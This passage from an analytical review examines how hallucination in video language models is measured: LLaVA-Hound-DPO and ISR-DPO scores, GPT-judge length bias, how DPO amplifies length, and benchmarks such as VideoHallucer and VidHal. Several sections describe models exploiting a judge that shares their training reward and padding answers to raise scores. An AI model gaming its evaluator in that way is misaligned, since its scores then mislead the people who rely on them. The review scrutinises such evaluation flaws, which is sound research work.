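In one of two examples of the improvement, the question is what moves a plastic glass of liquid into a bowl, and the reference answer is "bird". The SFT model answered that a person's hand moved it, while the DPO model answered that the parrot did, so the gain in correctness also removed a hallucination.

The other example is the cartoon clip for which the SFT model invented the line "I'm not scared of space". The question asks what the show is about, and the reference answer is "superhero". The DPO model's answer is that the show "appears to be about adventure and exploration", which Zhang and colleagues call more accurate. The new answer drops the false quotation, but it also drops the spacesuit and every other concrete detail, and it doesn't mention a superhero either. The model avoided a hallucination by making a vaguer claim.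 A strict judge would mark both answers wrong, so the example shows less hallucination without a clear gain in correctness.

Zhang and colleagues' captioning test was better suited to measuring hallucination. GPT-4V received the frames of a video and rated a model's caption from 0 to 6. The scale reserved 0 to 2 for captions with hallucinations and 3 to 6 for captions without them, with more informative captions rated higher within each group. The share of captions rated below 3 would have been a hallucination rate.

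They report this test only for models at the caption-training stage, with Video-LLaVA and GPT-4V for comparison, and not for the later LLaVA-Hound-SFT or LLaVA-Hound-DPO. They ran it to find out how much caption data the model needed. On videos from collections outside the training data, the score rose from 45.8% with a tenth of the captions to 54.3% with all of them. Scores for the SFT and DPO models would still be hard to interpret, because a single average mixes hallucination with coverage. A model whose captions went from "very informative, with hallucination" to "not informative, no hallucination" would gain only one point out of six.

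The published version claims less about hallucination than the April 2024 version. Zhang and colleagues originally opened by describing hallucination detection as a particular challenge in giving models feedback, but the 2025 abstract replaces that mention of hallucinations with one of open-ended conversations. They also removed a warning that one-word references hinder hallucination detection, and now call such references inadequate for evaluating long answers.

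### A test that shares the training reward

Zhang and colleagues built a second test from captions to avoid one-word reference answers. They took 2,000 videos from each of seven collections, three of which the model had trained on, and had ChatGPT write three questions and answers per video from GPT-4V's captions. The same judge graded the model's answers using the caption as evidence, and counted scores of 3 or more as correct.

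This makes the evidence richer, but it also makes the test closely resemble the training reward. For both the training and test data, GPT-4V wrote the captions and ChatGPT wrote the questions and reference answers. Zhang and colleagues chose the March version of GPT-3.5 as judge because they had used it to build the DPO data. DPO trained the model to prefer answers scoring 3 or more over lower-scoring ones, and the test uses the same threshold, counting how many answers score 3 or more.

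One result suggests that the overlap matters, at least in comparisons with other models. On the existing MSRVTT-QA questions, LLaVA-Hound-SFT beat Video-LLaVA by only 0.6 points under the March judge. On the caption-based questions about videos from the same collection, it won by 27 points (57.8% to 30.8%). Part of that gap must be real, because the new questions ask for detail and the Hound model had trained on detailed captions. But it had also trained on answers that ChatGPT wrote from such captions, and the reference answers in this test were produced the same way.

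In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this sort of overlap in text models. They trained small models on data from either GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5, then used both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to judge the results. Each judge tended to favour the model trained on its own data. The bias, measured as a relative increase in win rate, averaged 23.6% when the small model was trained on the judge's answers through SFT, and 5.2% when the judge supplied only preference labels for DPO. In another experiment, rewriting the answers to remove their style roughly halved the bias for this pair of judges.

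These figures come from different tasks and newer judges, so they can't be used to correct LLaVA-Hound's scores. But they suggest that the overlap inflates its lead over other models more than it inflates the gain from DPO, because the SFT and DPO versions both learned from ChatGPT's answers. The accuracy scores are consistent with this. On MSVD, MSRVTT and TGIF videos, DPO raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on the caption-based test, and by 7.2 points on the existing questions with the same March judge. If the model had mainly learned to increase its reward, the gap between those gains should be much wider.

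Testing with the training judge also risks rewarding answers that a separate judge would mark down. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained text models by reinforcement learning against various judges, then graded them with a separate, stronger one. When the training judge gave marks without reasoning first, its marks kept rising while the stronger judge's began to fall. Zhang and colleagues plotted accuracy during DPO training and found that it rose until about two and a half passes through the data. But they measured accuracy with the caption-based test, so the plot reveals little about whether a separate judge would have agreed. However, LLaVA-Hound trained only briefly on a fixed set of pairs, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit a judge than long reinforcement learning does.

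Regrading the same answers with an unrelated judge could have tested whether LLaVA-Hound's accuracy gain depended on GPT-3.5. If that judge also saw only the captions, it would have had the same trouble with details they leave out. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) reports a check of this kind, in which GPT-4.1 regraded answers first graded by a DeepSeek model and the new training method still performed better.

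Zhang and colleagues recommend the caption-based test only for development because the captions contain errors. They used it to choose their best model before running the public tests.

### Accuracy against the mean mark

In the caption-based test, accuracy and the mean mark come from the same grades, so the two can be compared. On MSVD-QA, DPO raised accuracy by 6.65 points, from 66.99% to 73.64%, but raised the mean mark only from 3.09 to 3.12.

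If the marks are whole numbers, as the prompt requires, each mark equals the number of levels the answer reaches. An answer with a mark of 4 reaches levels 1, 2, 3 and 4. Averaged over all answers, this gives

mean mark = 1 + P(at least 2) + P(at least 3) + P(at least 4) + P(5)

where each P is a share of the answers. P(at least 3) is the accuracy. It rose by 0.0665, which on its own would have raised the mean mark by the same amount. The mean rose by only 0.03, so the other three shares together must have fallen by 0.0365, or about 3.7 percentage points.

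| Caption-based test | Change in accuracy | Change in mean mark | Change in the other three shares combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | +6.65 points | 3.09 → 3.12 | −3.7 points |
| TGIF-QA | +7.87 points | 3.07 → 3.12 | −2.9 points |
| SSV2-QA | +13.82 points | 2.23 → 2.53 | +16.2 points |

Rounding in the published means could shift each figure in the last column by up to a point, which isn't enough to turn the fall on MSVD-QA or TGIF-QA into a rise. The other shares rose strongly on SSV2-QA, where the SFT model did worst, and by between 2.5 and 6.4 points on the remaining four sets. DPO therefore improved the marks fairly broadly on five of the seven sets. On MSVD-QA and TGIF-QA, more answers passed but some others got worse marks.

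The averages don't show which marks fell. More answers may have scored a 1, or fewer may have scored a 4 or a 5. On MSVD-QA, a net 7 in every 100 answers might have moved up from 2 to 3 while 4 others dropped from 5 to 4. A loss of top marks would not be surprising, because the training treated a 3 as no worse than a 5.

Lower marks also don't establish that hallucination increased. An answer can drop from 5 to 4 because it leaves out a detail, as the vaguer answer about the cartoon does, or because it adds a false one. If omissions caused the drop, the DPO model could well hallucinate less on these two sets. If false additions caused it, the model could hallucinate more despite its higher accuracy score.

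## ISR-DPO, where scores rose as answers grew longer

LLaVA-Hound-DPO went through one round of preference training. In *i-SRT*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024) started from the same data and trained for nine rounds, with the model judging its own answers. They later renamed the method ISR-DPO, for iterative self-retrospective direct preference optimization. They also trained a simpler version as a baseline and reported that its accuracy rose even as its answers grew long, strayed from the question and became less grounded in the video.

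This kind of training can unintentionally favour invented content. Suppose a model gives two answers to the carrot question, "Sliced carrots" and "Sliced carrots, which she drops into a simmering broth", and the clip never shows what is in the pot. A judge that favours fuller answers picks the second without checking the broth against the clip, and DPO makes that whole answer more likely. In the next round both answers tend to be longer, and the judge again picks the fuller one without checking the added detail.

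Later sentences may also be less reliable than earlier ones. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites research on image captions in which a model relied more on its own text, and less on the image, as the caption grew. The paper adds that question answering usually limits length, but this is less true when a model answers a simple question in 100 words.

### Nine rounds of training

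The first round used the existing LLaVA-Hound preference pairs, so it produced a near copy of LLaVA-Hound-DPO. In each later round, the current model answered every training question twice, at a temperature of 0.7, and chose the answer it judged better. DPO then trained the next model on those choices, so the ninth model came after eight rounds of self-judging. The videos and questions stayed the same throughout.

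The baseline judge, which Ahn and colleagues call self-rewarding, receives the video, the question and the two answers. ISR-DPO also gives the judge a detailed description of the video. The model writes this description itself, using its description from the previous round as a draft. Ahn and colleagues hope that a judge given the visible facts in writing will choose by those facts instead of by length.

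The description is flawed as evidence because the same model writes the answers, the description and the verdict, so one misperception can affect all three. The model also writes the description without seeing the question or the answers, so it may omit the detail in dispute. For one aquarium clip, the description grows from 22 words about Betta fish in the first round to 110 words about goldfish in the ninth. Ahn and colleagues present this as better grounding. The ninth description is more specific, but it contradicts itself by saying that one fish is resting on a rock and then that every fish is in motion.

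### What the extra words contained

One test question asks why a video recommends lip gloss over lipstick. According to the reference answer, text on the screen reads "Lipgloss is easier to touch up than lipstick!" The baseline's answers to this question grew longer, as follows.

| Round | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 words | Lip gloss is easier to apply and less messy |
| 5 | 91 words | Adds the on-screen text, a second quotation about lip balm in a tube, and remarks on practicality |
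| 9 | 107 words | Adds that lip gloss suits touch-ups on the go, and that the video seems to promote it as user-friendly |

The fifth answer quotes the on-screen text that the first missed, so a judge would be right to prefer the longer answer. The ninth keeps both quotations and adds assumptions. All three answers open with the same sentence, which missed the point in round 1.

Ahn and colleagues use the ninth lip-gloss answer to illustrate hallucination. They apply that word, and their term "verbosity hallucination", to any content irrelevant to the video or the question, including true but needless sentences as well as false ones. Most of the answer's extra material is repetition or mild inference, so much of it is padding under the narrower definition of hallucination as an unsupported claim.

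The baseline fails more clearly in the long-jump example. Its 97-word answer from the ninth round describes a sprint and twice has the athlete crossing a finish line. ISR-DPO's 64-word answer describes the athlete jumping and landing in a sand pit, and suggests "a long jump or a similar track event". In another clip, on-screen text gives the weight of a discus as 1.5 kg. ISR-DPO repeats that figure, while the baseline lists 5, 5.5 and 6 kg and attributes all three to the on-screen text. In both cases the baseline's answer is wrong as well as hallucinated, so a correctness score would reflect the problem.

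A question about a welder's protective gear is harder to score. The reference answer is a helmet and gloves, and both models' answers include them. The baseline's 94-word answer adds a long-sleeved shirt, dark clothing and a face shield, while ISR-DPO's 63-word answer mostly adds general remarks about safety. The shirt could go unchecked, like the dog in the carrot example.

### Accuracy with and without the description

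The main comparison uses the GPT-judged, caption-based test from Zhang and colleagues. On MSVD-QA, the model scored 74.33% after the first round. After the ninth, it scored 78.73% without the description and 80.36% with it. On MSRVTT-QA, the score rose from 68.18% to 73.42% without the description and to 75.42% with it.

The baseline thus achieved 73% of ISR-DPO's gain on MSVD-QA and 72% on MSRVTT-QA. If accuracy measured hallucination, these gains would mean that the baseline hallucinated less, but its own developers describe it as increasingly ungrounded.

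Both accounts can be true. The fifth lip-gloss answer is more correct than the first because it says more, and a long answer has more chances to include what the reference contains. Some of the gain may also come from the GPT judge's bias toward longer answers. The accuracy figures can't separate these explanations, but the average marks provide a little more evidence. The last two columns below repeat the earlier calculation for LLaVA-Hound-DPO. They show the combined change, in points relative to that model, in the shares of answers reaching marks of 2, 4 and 5.

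| Caption-based test | LLaVA-Hound-DPO: accuracy | Baseline, round 9 | ISR-DPO, round 9 | Other shares: baseline | Other shares: ISR-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 73.64% | 78.73% | 80.36% | −3.1 | +1.3 |
| MSRVTT-QA | 68.29% | 73.42% | 75.42% | −3.1 | −0.1 |
| TGIF-QA | 74.00% | 77.10% | 78.58% | −6.1 | −4.6 |
| SSV2-QA | 48.89% | 54.34% | 54.66% | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| ActivityNet-QA | 76.62% | 81.96% | 82.99% | −0.3 | +1.6 |
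| VIDAL-QA | 70.06% | 76.71% | 79.00% | −1.7 | +0.1 |
| WebVid-QA | 79.82% | 87.24% | 88.11% | +2.6 | +2.7 |

Rounding could shift the last two columns by up to a point. Even so, the baseline's other shares fell on five of the seven sets, while ISR-DPO's fell clearly only on TGIF-QA. More of the baseline's answers passed, but some of its other answers scored lower. One would expect this pattern from padded answers, though a judge can take marks off for irrelevance as easily as for a false claim.

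The description raised accuracy by an average of only 1.4 points over the baseline, and the gain depended on the description's quality. When the model wrote a new description each round without using its earlier draft, accuracy on SSV2-QA and WebVid-QA fell below the baseline's.

### Agreement with people

The difference between the two judges looks much larger when their choices are compared with people's. Ahn and colleagues took 100 questions, each with two answers from their model, and had 15 annotators per question choose the better answer. The judge without the description agreed with the human choice 59% of the time, and the judge with it agreed 75% of the time. With only 100 questions, the margin of error on the 59% is roughly 10 points either way, so the judge without the description may have done little better than random guessing, which would give about 50%. A model trained on that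 judge's choices still beat LLaVA-Hound-DPO on all seven sets.

The annotators were told to penalise digression as well as speculation, even when the speculation was plausible. A judge that favours long answers would therefore disagree with them even if every sentence in those answers were true. The 16-point difference is good evidence that the description makes the judge's choices more like people's, but weaker evidence about invented content.

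GPT-4 also compared the two models' ninth-round answers and preferred ISR-DPO's on every dataset. Ahn and colleagues cite this as evidence that ISR-DPO mitigates verbosity hallucination. But GPT-4 judged from text alone and was instructed that a response should not contain sentences unrelated to the question, so it could have preferred ISR-DPO's answers just because they contained fewer such sentences.

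The paper does not measure how often either model hallucinates, per answer or per claim. Its evidence that the baseline hallucinates more is average answer lengths and examples chosen to show the contrast. The claim may well be right, since the baseline did invent the finish line and the discus weights. But the size of the difference is unknown because no one counted the unsupported claims in a random sample of answers.

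### Why model judges prefer fuller answers

Other research makes the baseline judge's poor agreement with people less surprising. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that are given an image and choose between two answers about it. Removing the image barely affected them. On one set of human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it.

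The judges mostly responded to how much an answer offered beyond a minimal reply. In one example, the question asked for the name of a park, but the image didn't show the name. One answer declined to name the park, and the other gave a name and claimed it was carved on a bench. The judge picked the answer with the invented name, although the same model, when asked directly, replied that the name could not be determined.

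People preferred the fuller answer in 68% of the pairs in that set, so always choosing the fuller answer would have agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4o did. Zou and colleagues measured the bias by comparing a judge's accuracy when people preferred the fuller answer with its accuracy when they preferred the other one. For GPT-4o the gap was 59.0 points. Equalising the answers' lengths reduced it to 44.6, so length accounts for only part of the preference.

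Their remedy resembles the description in ISR-DPO, but here the judge first rewrites the candidate answers to remove claims that the image doesn't support, then compares the originals with the corrected text. The corrected text therefore covers the details that the answers assert, which a general description of a video often doesn't.

Written evidence can reduce length bias without removing it. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports that the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 93.4% of a set of bird questions correctly when the correct option was longer and 26.6% when it was shorter. With captions from GPT-4o, the figures were 70.75% and 48.5%. The gap shrank from 66.8 points to 22.25, partly because accuracy fell on questions where the length bias had been helping.

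A judge's reaction to style can distort even a direct test for hallucination. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers reworded 96 answers about images but kept the underlying claims. They changed phrases such as "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". All three model judges scored the altered answers higher and flagged fewer of them as hallucinated. In an existing set of model-labelled preference pairs, preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as rejected ones.

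Most of the models tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026) preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. *AudioJudge* (2025) found that models judging speech preferred the longer of two equally good answers, but this bias hardly changed the ranking of the systems under test because it didn't favour any particular system. In a comparison of one model before and after preference training, the same bias would favour the trained version if training makes the answers longer.

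### How DPO magnifies a small difference in length

A slight preference for length in the labels can make a model's answers much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained text models on two sets of human preferences. Preferred answers were on average about 5% longer than rejected ones in a set of dialogues and about 8% longer in a set of summaries. The models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

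Answers grew longer partly because DPO adds up log-probabilities over every token in an answer. With β at 0.1, an update that makes each token of a preferred answer 1% more likely raises the margin u by 0.02 for a 20-token answer and by 0.10 for a 100-token one. Training can therefore reduce its loss more easily by making long preferred answers more likely. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes DPO's verbosity to this sensitivity to length. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) counters it by sampling the same number of tokens from each answer in a pair.

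Park and colleagues instead add a term to the margin, α(|y_w| − |y_l|), with length in tokens. With α at 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a margin of 0.5 instead of 0. The pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − σ(u), which falls from 0.50 to 0.38, or rises to 0.62 if the preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter. The model thus learns most from pairs whose shorter answer was preferred. On dialogue, the resulting models won up to about 20% more often than ordinary DPO models with the same average answer length, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to favor long answers. These were text models, and the experiments didn't measure hallucination.

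DPO can shorten answers just as easily. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge preferred the shorter answer in 68% of the pairs used for training, and the trained model's answers became much shorter. Balancing long and short answers across the whole dataset didn't help, because DPO learns from the difference between the two answers in each pair.

### Pairs matched in length and style

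The natural remedy is to build preference pairs whose answers differ in accuracy but not in length. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) used DPO to reduce hallucination in image models. When the preferred answers were about half as long as the rejected ones, the trained model's captions shrank by more than 70%. With length-matched pairs, captions stayed near their original length. A model that writes much less will usually make fewer unsupported claims even if it interprets images no more accurately, so training on length-matched pairs gives a fairer test of whether accuracy improved.

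*Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) describes the opposite imbalance. In its original preference pairs, 164 answers were rejected for being too short and only 60 for being too long, which pushed the model towards longer descriptions. When the two numbers were equal, 97.4% of the largest model's descriptions met the length target. The researchers also balanced vocabulary and ran each condition only once, so they can't attribute the whole improvement to balancing length.

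Matching the lengths of the two answers in each training pair may not keep a model's answers from changing length. In the speech experiment, answers still became shorter when the two in each pair differed by no more than about 30 characters. The judge preferred a colloquial style, and colloquial answers tend to be brief. A video model trained on pairs of equal length could likewise learn a style that tends to include more detail, and its answers could grow longer.

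Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also match style in *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*. They start from a reliable caption of a video segment and have a language model write a version with one deliberate error, such as a wrong colour, count or order of events. The language model then corrects that error without changing the surrounding wording. They pair the false version with this corrected text instead of the original caption, which keeps the two close in style. They also look for words that are much more common in true captions than in false ones, or the reverse, and remove the most affected captions over 15 passes.

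The labels are still imperfect, as human annotators agreed with 97.5% of those for supported captions but only 78.0% of those for hallucinated ones. Pu and colleagues used the data to train a separate judge that takes the video as input. On HAVEN questions rewritten as captions, it reached 72.9% accuracy, compared with 63.7% for its base model.

They then used this judge to help train a video model that lists timestamped observations before answering. The judge estimates how well the video supports each observation. Once there are three or more, the reward is the average of those estimates, so an extra observation raises the reward only if it is better supported than the others on average. The model receives this reward only when its final answer scores above 0.5 for correctness. Among correct answers, training favours those whose observations the video supports, but it does not check details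 that appear only in the final answer.

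## How video hallucination benchmarks test objects, events and order

Since 2024, researchers have built video benchmarks specifically to test for hallucination. Most give the model a false claim about what happened in a video and check whether it agrees. Because the developers wrote the claim, they don't need a GPT judge to find the error. But a model can be much better at rejecting false claims than at describing a video without inventing anything, or the reverse.

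### Questions about things that did not happen

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each basic question, whose correct answer is yes, with a hallucinated question, whose correct answer is no. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

One pair of questions in the *VideoHallucer* dataset is about a video on cooking beef tacos. The basic question is whether, based on the video, we should drain off the fat and transfer the meat to a bowl. The hallucinated question is whether we should fill the taco shells and top them with sour cream, cheddar and lettuce. People do make tacos this way, but the annotators had cut that step from the clip, so the correct answer is no.

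Here the false claim is about something that isn't in the video. Other questions contradict the video, for instance by naming the wrong object or reversing two events. The benchmark covers five kinds of hallucination, with 200 pairs for each. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three models answered correctly.

| What the hallucinated question gets wrong | Gemini 1.5 Pro | PLLaVA, 7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, 7B |
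|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and how they interact | 52.0 | 60.0 | 51.5 |
| Details such as counts or on-screen text | 53.5 | 57.0 | 38.0 |
| Order, timing or length of events | 18.5 | 23.5 | 28.0 |
| True in general, but absent from the video | 16.5 | 9.5 | 14.0 |
| False in general, and absent from the video | 48.5 | 40.5 | 28.5 |
| **Overall** | **37.8** | **38.1** | **32.0** |

The overall score is an unweighted average of the five rows, so it can hide large differences between them. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO has the lowest overall score but the best score on questions about time. All three models scored far higher on objects than on time, and they scored lowest on missing steps, such as the taco filling.

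That last result is hard to interpret because the question is ambiguous. A question that begins "Based on the video, should we" and goes on to ask about filling the taco shells can be about what the clip contains or a request for cooking advice, and "yes" is a sensible reply to the request. The three people who took the test averaged 85% overall, and their scores correlated only moderately with one another (0.557), so some questions probably confused them too.

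Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, chose their videos to set a trap. A model that has read about many people drinking coffee, or seen many pictures of people riding bicycles, may report the usual event whenever it sees a person with a cup or a bicycle. The benchmark has 400 videos and 711 questions in three groups:

- Some videos show a rare event throughout. In one, a car drives along a zebra crossing while several people stand in the traffic lane. The question is whether the car is in the lane while the pedestrians wait on the crossing.
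- Others mix common and rare events. A woman paddles along on a board and then falls into the water, and the model has to say whether anything unexpected happened.
- The rest show ordinary events with a misleading question, such as whether a person is drinking coffee when they are doing something else.

Models also have to describe the videos in the first two groups in their own words. GPT-4o correctly answered 83.3% of the yes/no questions about rare events, 92.8% of those about mixed videos and 100% of the misleading ones. Several open models did well only on the mixed videos. ShareGPT4Video scored 67.9% on those, but 11.4% on rare events and 6.9% on misleading questions.

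This is probably because the questions in the rare and misleading groups are about events that did not happen, so the correct answer is no. A model that always answers yes therefore fails both groups, while one that always answers no gets full marks in both without using the video. *EventHallusion* scores each question separately, so it does not guard against models that always answer no.

### How pairs expose a habit of answering yes

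Suppose a model ignores the video and says yes with probability p. It answers a share p of the basic questions correctly and a share 1 − p of the hallucinated ones, which averages 50% whatever p is. Scored question by question, a model that always says yes looks the same as one that flips a coin. With pairs, the expected score is

P(both correct) = p × (1 − p)

A model that guesses at random gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. This pair score falls to 9% for a model that says yes nine times in ten, and to zero for one that always says yes. Ignorance of the video therefore can't fully explain a pair score well below 25%. The model must also be giving the same answer to both questions much of the time.

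The results from Wang and colleagues show how much difference this makes.

| Model | Basic questions | Hallucinated questions | Average of the two | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-ChatGPT | 92.8% | 10.4% | 51.6% | 6.4% |
| Video-LLaVA | 95.1% | 20.3% | 57.7% | 17.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, 7B | 62.5% | 60.9% | 61.7% | 32.0% |
| PLLaVA, 34B | 90.8% | 50.8% | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 74.2% | 74.7% | 53.3% |
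| People | 90.0% | 88.8% | 89.4% | 85.0% |

On basic questions alone, Video-LLaVA beats the human volunteers. It also says yes to about four in five of the false claims.

The *VideoHallucer* leaderboard reports two measures of a model's bias toward answering yes. The first is the share of questions the model answered yes minus the share whose correct answer is yes, and is ideally zero. The second is the share of the model's wrong answers that were yes, and should be near 0.5. Video-LLaVA scores 0.36 on the first and 0.91 on the second, while GPT-4o scores −0.02 and 0.43.

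These measures can mislead when a model doesn't answer in the required form. Many of VideoChat2's replies, for example, were probably neither yes nor no. Wang and colleagues conclude from its value of −0.24 that it tends to say no. A model with that tendency should get most of the hallucinated questions right, because the correct answer to them is no, but VideoChat2 got only 25.8% of them right.

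How much preference training appears to reduce hallucination also depends on whether questions are scored in pairs or singly. Wang and colleagues credit DPO with significantly reducing bias and hallucination in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO, because the model's training data otherwise resembled Video-LLaVA's. Its pair score is 14.2 points higher than Video-LLaVA's, but its average over single questions is only 4.0 points higher.

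Most of the difference comes from how often each model answers yes. Assuming every wrong answer was the opposite of the correct one, Video-LLaVA answered yes to about 87% of the questions and LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO to about 51%. Two models that answered yes at those rates without using the video would score 11% and 25% on pairs. That 14-point gap is as large as the one Wang and colleagues observed.

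LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO seems somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones. It answered yes to true claims 23 points more often than to false ones, compared with 15 points for Video-LLaVA. But these are two different models, so the difference can't be attributed to DPO alone. A model can also score much higher on this test just by answering yes less often, without processing the video any better. The same caution applies to any before-and-after comparison on *VideoHallucer*, including the later retest of LLaVA-Hound-DPO. The separate scores for basic and hallucinated questions are more informative than the pair score alone.

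A model that gives the same answer to both questions in a pair can score almost zero. *ELV-Halluc* (2026), which also uses pairs, attributes a lowest score of 1% to this. It tries to isolate one type of hallucination by subtracting the score on one such task from the score on another, and it treats a small difference as good. When Gong and colleagues ran it on EVA, a video agent, EVA answered 0.6% of the pairs correctly, yet its difference of −0.5 was the best of five systems. Two scores near zero can't differ by much, so the difference doesn't measure how much EVA hallucinates. Gong and colleagues similarly say that the score alone can't show whether the model or the metric failed.

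### Actions, order and scene changes

Li, Im and Fazli (2024), in *VidHalluc*, pair videos instead of questions. They searched for clips that an image-and-text encoder (CLIP or SigLIP) represents almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, represents differently. Many video models use an image-and-text encoder, so they should easily confuse such clips. The benchmark has 5,002 videos and 9,295 questions. Software generated most of the questions from existing captions. People checked the questions and corrected about 11% of them.

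For actions, the model gets the same yes/no question about both clips in a pair, and the correct answer is yes for one clip and no for the other. It also gets a multiple-choice question with four options, including the action from the other clip.

The order test joins two consecutive clips, and the model must put their actions in order. One item lists cleaning the sinks before placing a bottle with blue liquid, but the correct order is the reverse. In the scene test, the model must say whether the setting changes and, if so, from what to what, for example from a hallway to a bedroom.

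| Model | Action, yes/no pairs | Action, multiple choice | Order | Scene changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.2 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 64.0 |
| VideoLLaMA2, 7B | 50.0 | 83.8 | 26.2 | 65.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video, 34B | 26.6 | 77.6 | 21.3 | 44.4 |
| Video-LLaVA, 7B | 26.8 | 64.5 | 27.2 | 29.6 |
| People | 95.1 | 93.3 | 90.2 | 87.4 |

LLaVA-NeXT-Video identified the action in 77.6% of the multiple-choice questions but got only 26.6% of the yes/no pairs about the same actions right. Li, Im and Fazli attribute the gap to the multiple-choice options, which the model can compare with each other. A tendency to answer yes would also produce a gap, because it would make the model fail yes/no pairs without affecting its multiple-choice answers. Under either explanation, the model's apparent rate of action hallucination differs by 51 points between the two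 formats.

The order scores also need careful interpretation. Putting two actions in a random order would be right half the time, yet three of the models in the table scored below 30%. In nearly half of the wrong answers, models reported only one action, which the question explicitly allows if they detect only one. *VidHalluc* counts these answers as hallucinations, although they leave out an action without misstating the order of events.

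Sixty per cent of the scene score depends on whether the model detects a change, and forty per cent on how closely its descriptions of the two scenes resemble the reference. The detection part is calculated as ((MCC + 1)/2)², where MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the truth. A model with an MCC of 0 therefore still scores 0.25 on detection, which adds 15 points to its scene score out of 100.

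A method can also improve a model's order score without changing its action score. Li, Im and Fazli tested a method that needs no training and gives more weight to the most prominent regions of each frame. It raised VideoLLaMA2's order score from 26.2% to 44.5% but left its yes/no action score at 50.0%. A method that reduces hallucination in one column of this table may therefore not reduce it in another.

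Relations between events have since become a subject of their own, as in *VERHallu* (2026).

### Ranking captions by how wrong they are

*VidHal* (Choong, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) has a model rank three captions for each of 1,000 videos, one true, one slightly wrong and one badly wrong. Unlike a yes/no question, this task distinguishes slight errors from serious ones. For the clip of the woman with the carrot, the three captions might be that she slices it, that she peels it and that she throws it away.

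GPT-4o wrote the false captions. When people ranked a sample of 100 sets, their majority order matched the intended one 87% of the time, so a model with a perfect score would still sometimes disagree with most people.

The ranking score is a form of normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure used to evaluate search engines. The true caption is worth 3 points, the slightly wrong one 2 and the badly wrong one 1. Each caption's points are divided by the logarithm of one plus its position, and the sum is rescaled so that the right order gets 1 and the reverse order gets 0. Three captions can be ranked in only six ways.

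| Model's order, best caption first | Score |
|---|---|
| True, slightly wrong, badly wrong | 1.00 |
| True, badly wrong, slightly wrong | 0.87 |
| Slightly wrong, true, badly wrong | 0.63 |
| Slightly wrong, badly wrong, true | 0.37 |
| Badly wrong, true, slightly wrong | 0.13 |
| Badly wrong, slightly wrong, true | 0.00 |

Random ranking averages 0.5. A model that always finds the true caption but orders the other two at random would average about 0.93, so most of the score depends on finding the true caption.

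Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model Choong and colleagues tested, picked the true caption for 81.4% of the videos and scored 0.876 for ranking. GPT-4.1 scored 77.7% and 0.845. The open model LongVU picked the true caption for 79.5% of the videos, more than GPT-4.1, but scored only 0.453 when ranking all three captions at once, which is worse than chance. It scored 0.846 when given the captions two at a time, so it could evidently compare captions but had trouble ranking three together.

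Models did best on actions and objects and worst on direction of movement and the order of events. Larger models were not reliably better. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL picked the true caption for 76% of the videos, and the 72-billion-parameter version did so for 74%.

*VideoHallucer* and *VidHal* both found that models handle objects better than order. *EventHallusion* found that two leading models recognised objects about as well as people did, but did far worse than people on events. On *VidHalluc*, though, GPT-4o did about as well on order as on yes/no questions about actions. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well have closed part of the gap.

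### What a model can answer without watching

Even when questions are paired, a model can use clues in their wording. Two of the hallucinated questions in *VideoHallucer* are whether we should put a hash brown mixture in a preheated barbecue grill and whether we should fry falafel in lard. The answer to both is no, which a model could suspect from knowledge of cooking alone. A model with more general knowledge could therefore score higher on such pairs without following the video any better.

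One frame is often enough to answer a benchmark question. Wang and colleagues gave two image models only the middle frame of each video. On the pairs about objects, LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.5%, slightly above PLLaVA with video (60.0%) and not far below GPT-4o (66.0%). Choong and colleagues replaced each video with its most representative frame and found that many models, especially small ones, mostly gave the same rankings as they had with the full video, including the wrong ones. A good score on objects is therefore weak evidence that a model follows what happens over time.

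### Accuracy under another name

HAVEN, the benchmark in which Gao and colleagues equate higher accuracy with less hallucination, has the most elaborate design of the group. Each of its 6,497 questions combines one of three causes of hallucination with one of three subjects (objects, scenes or events). The causes are a conflict with the model's prior knowledge, a conflict within the task (such as a question that doesn't fit the video) and a lack of ability, mainly in counting.

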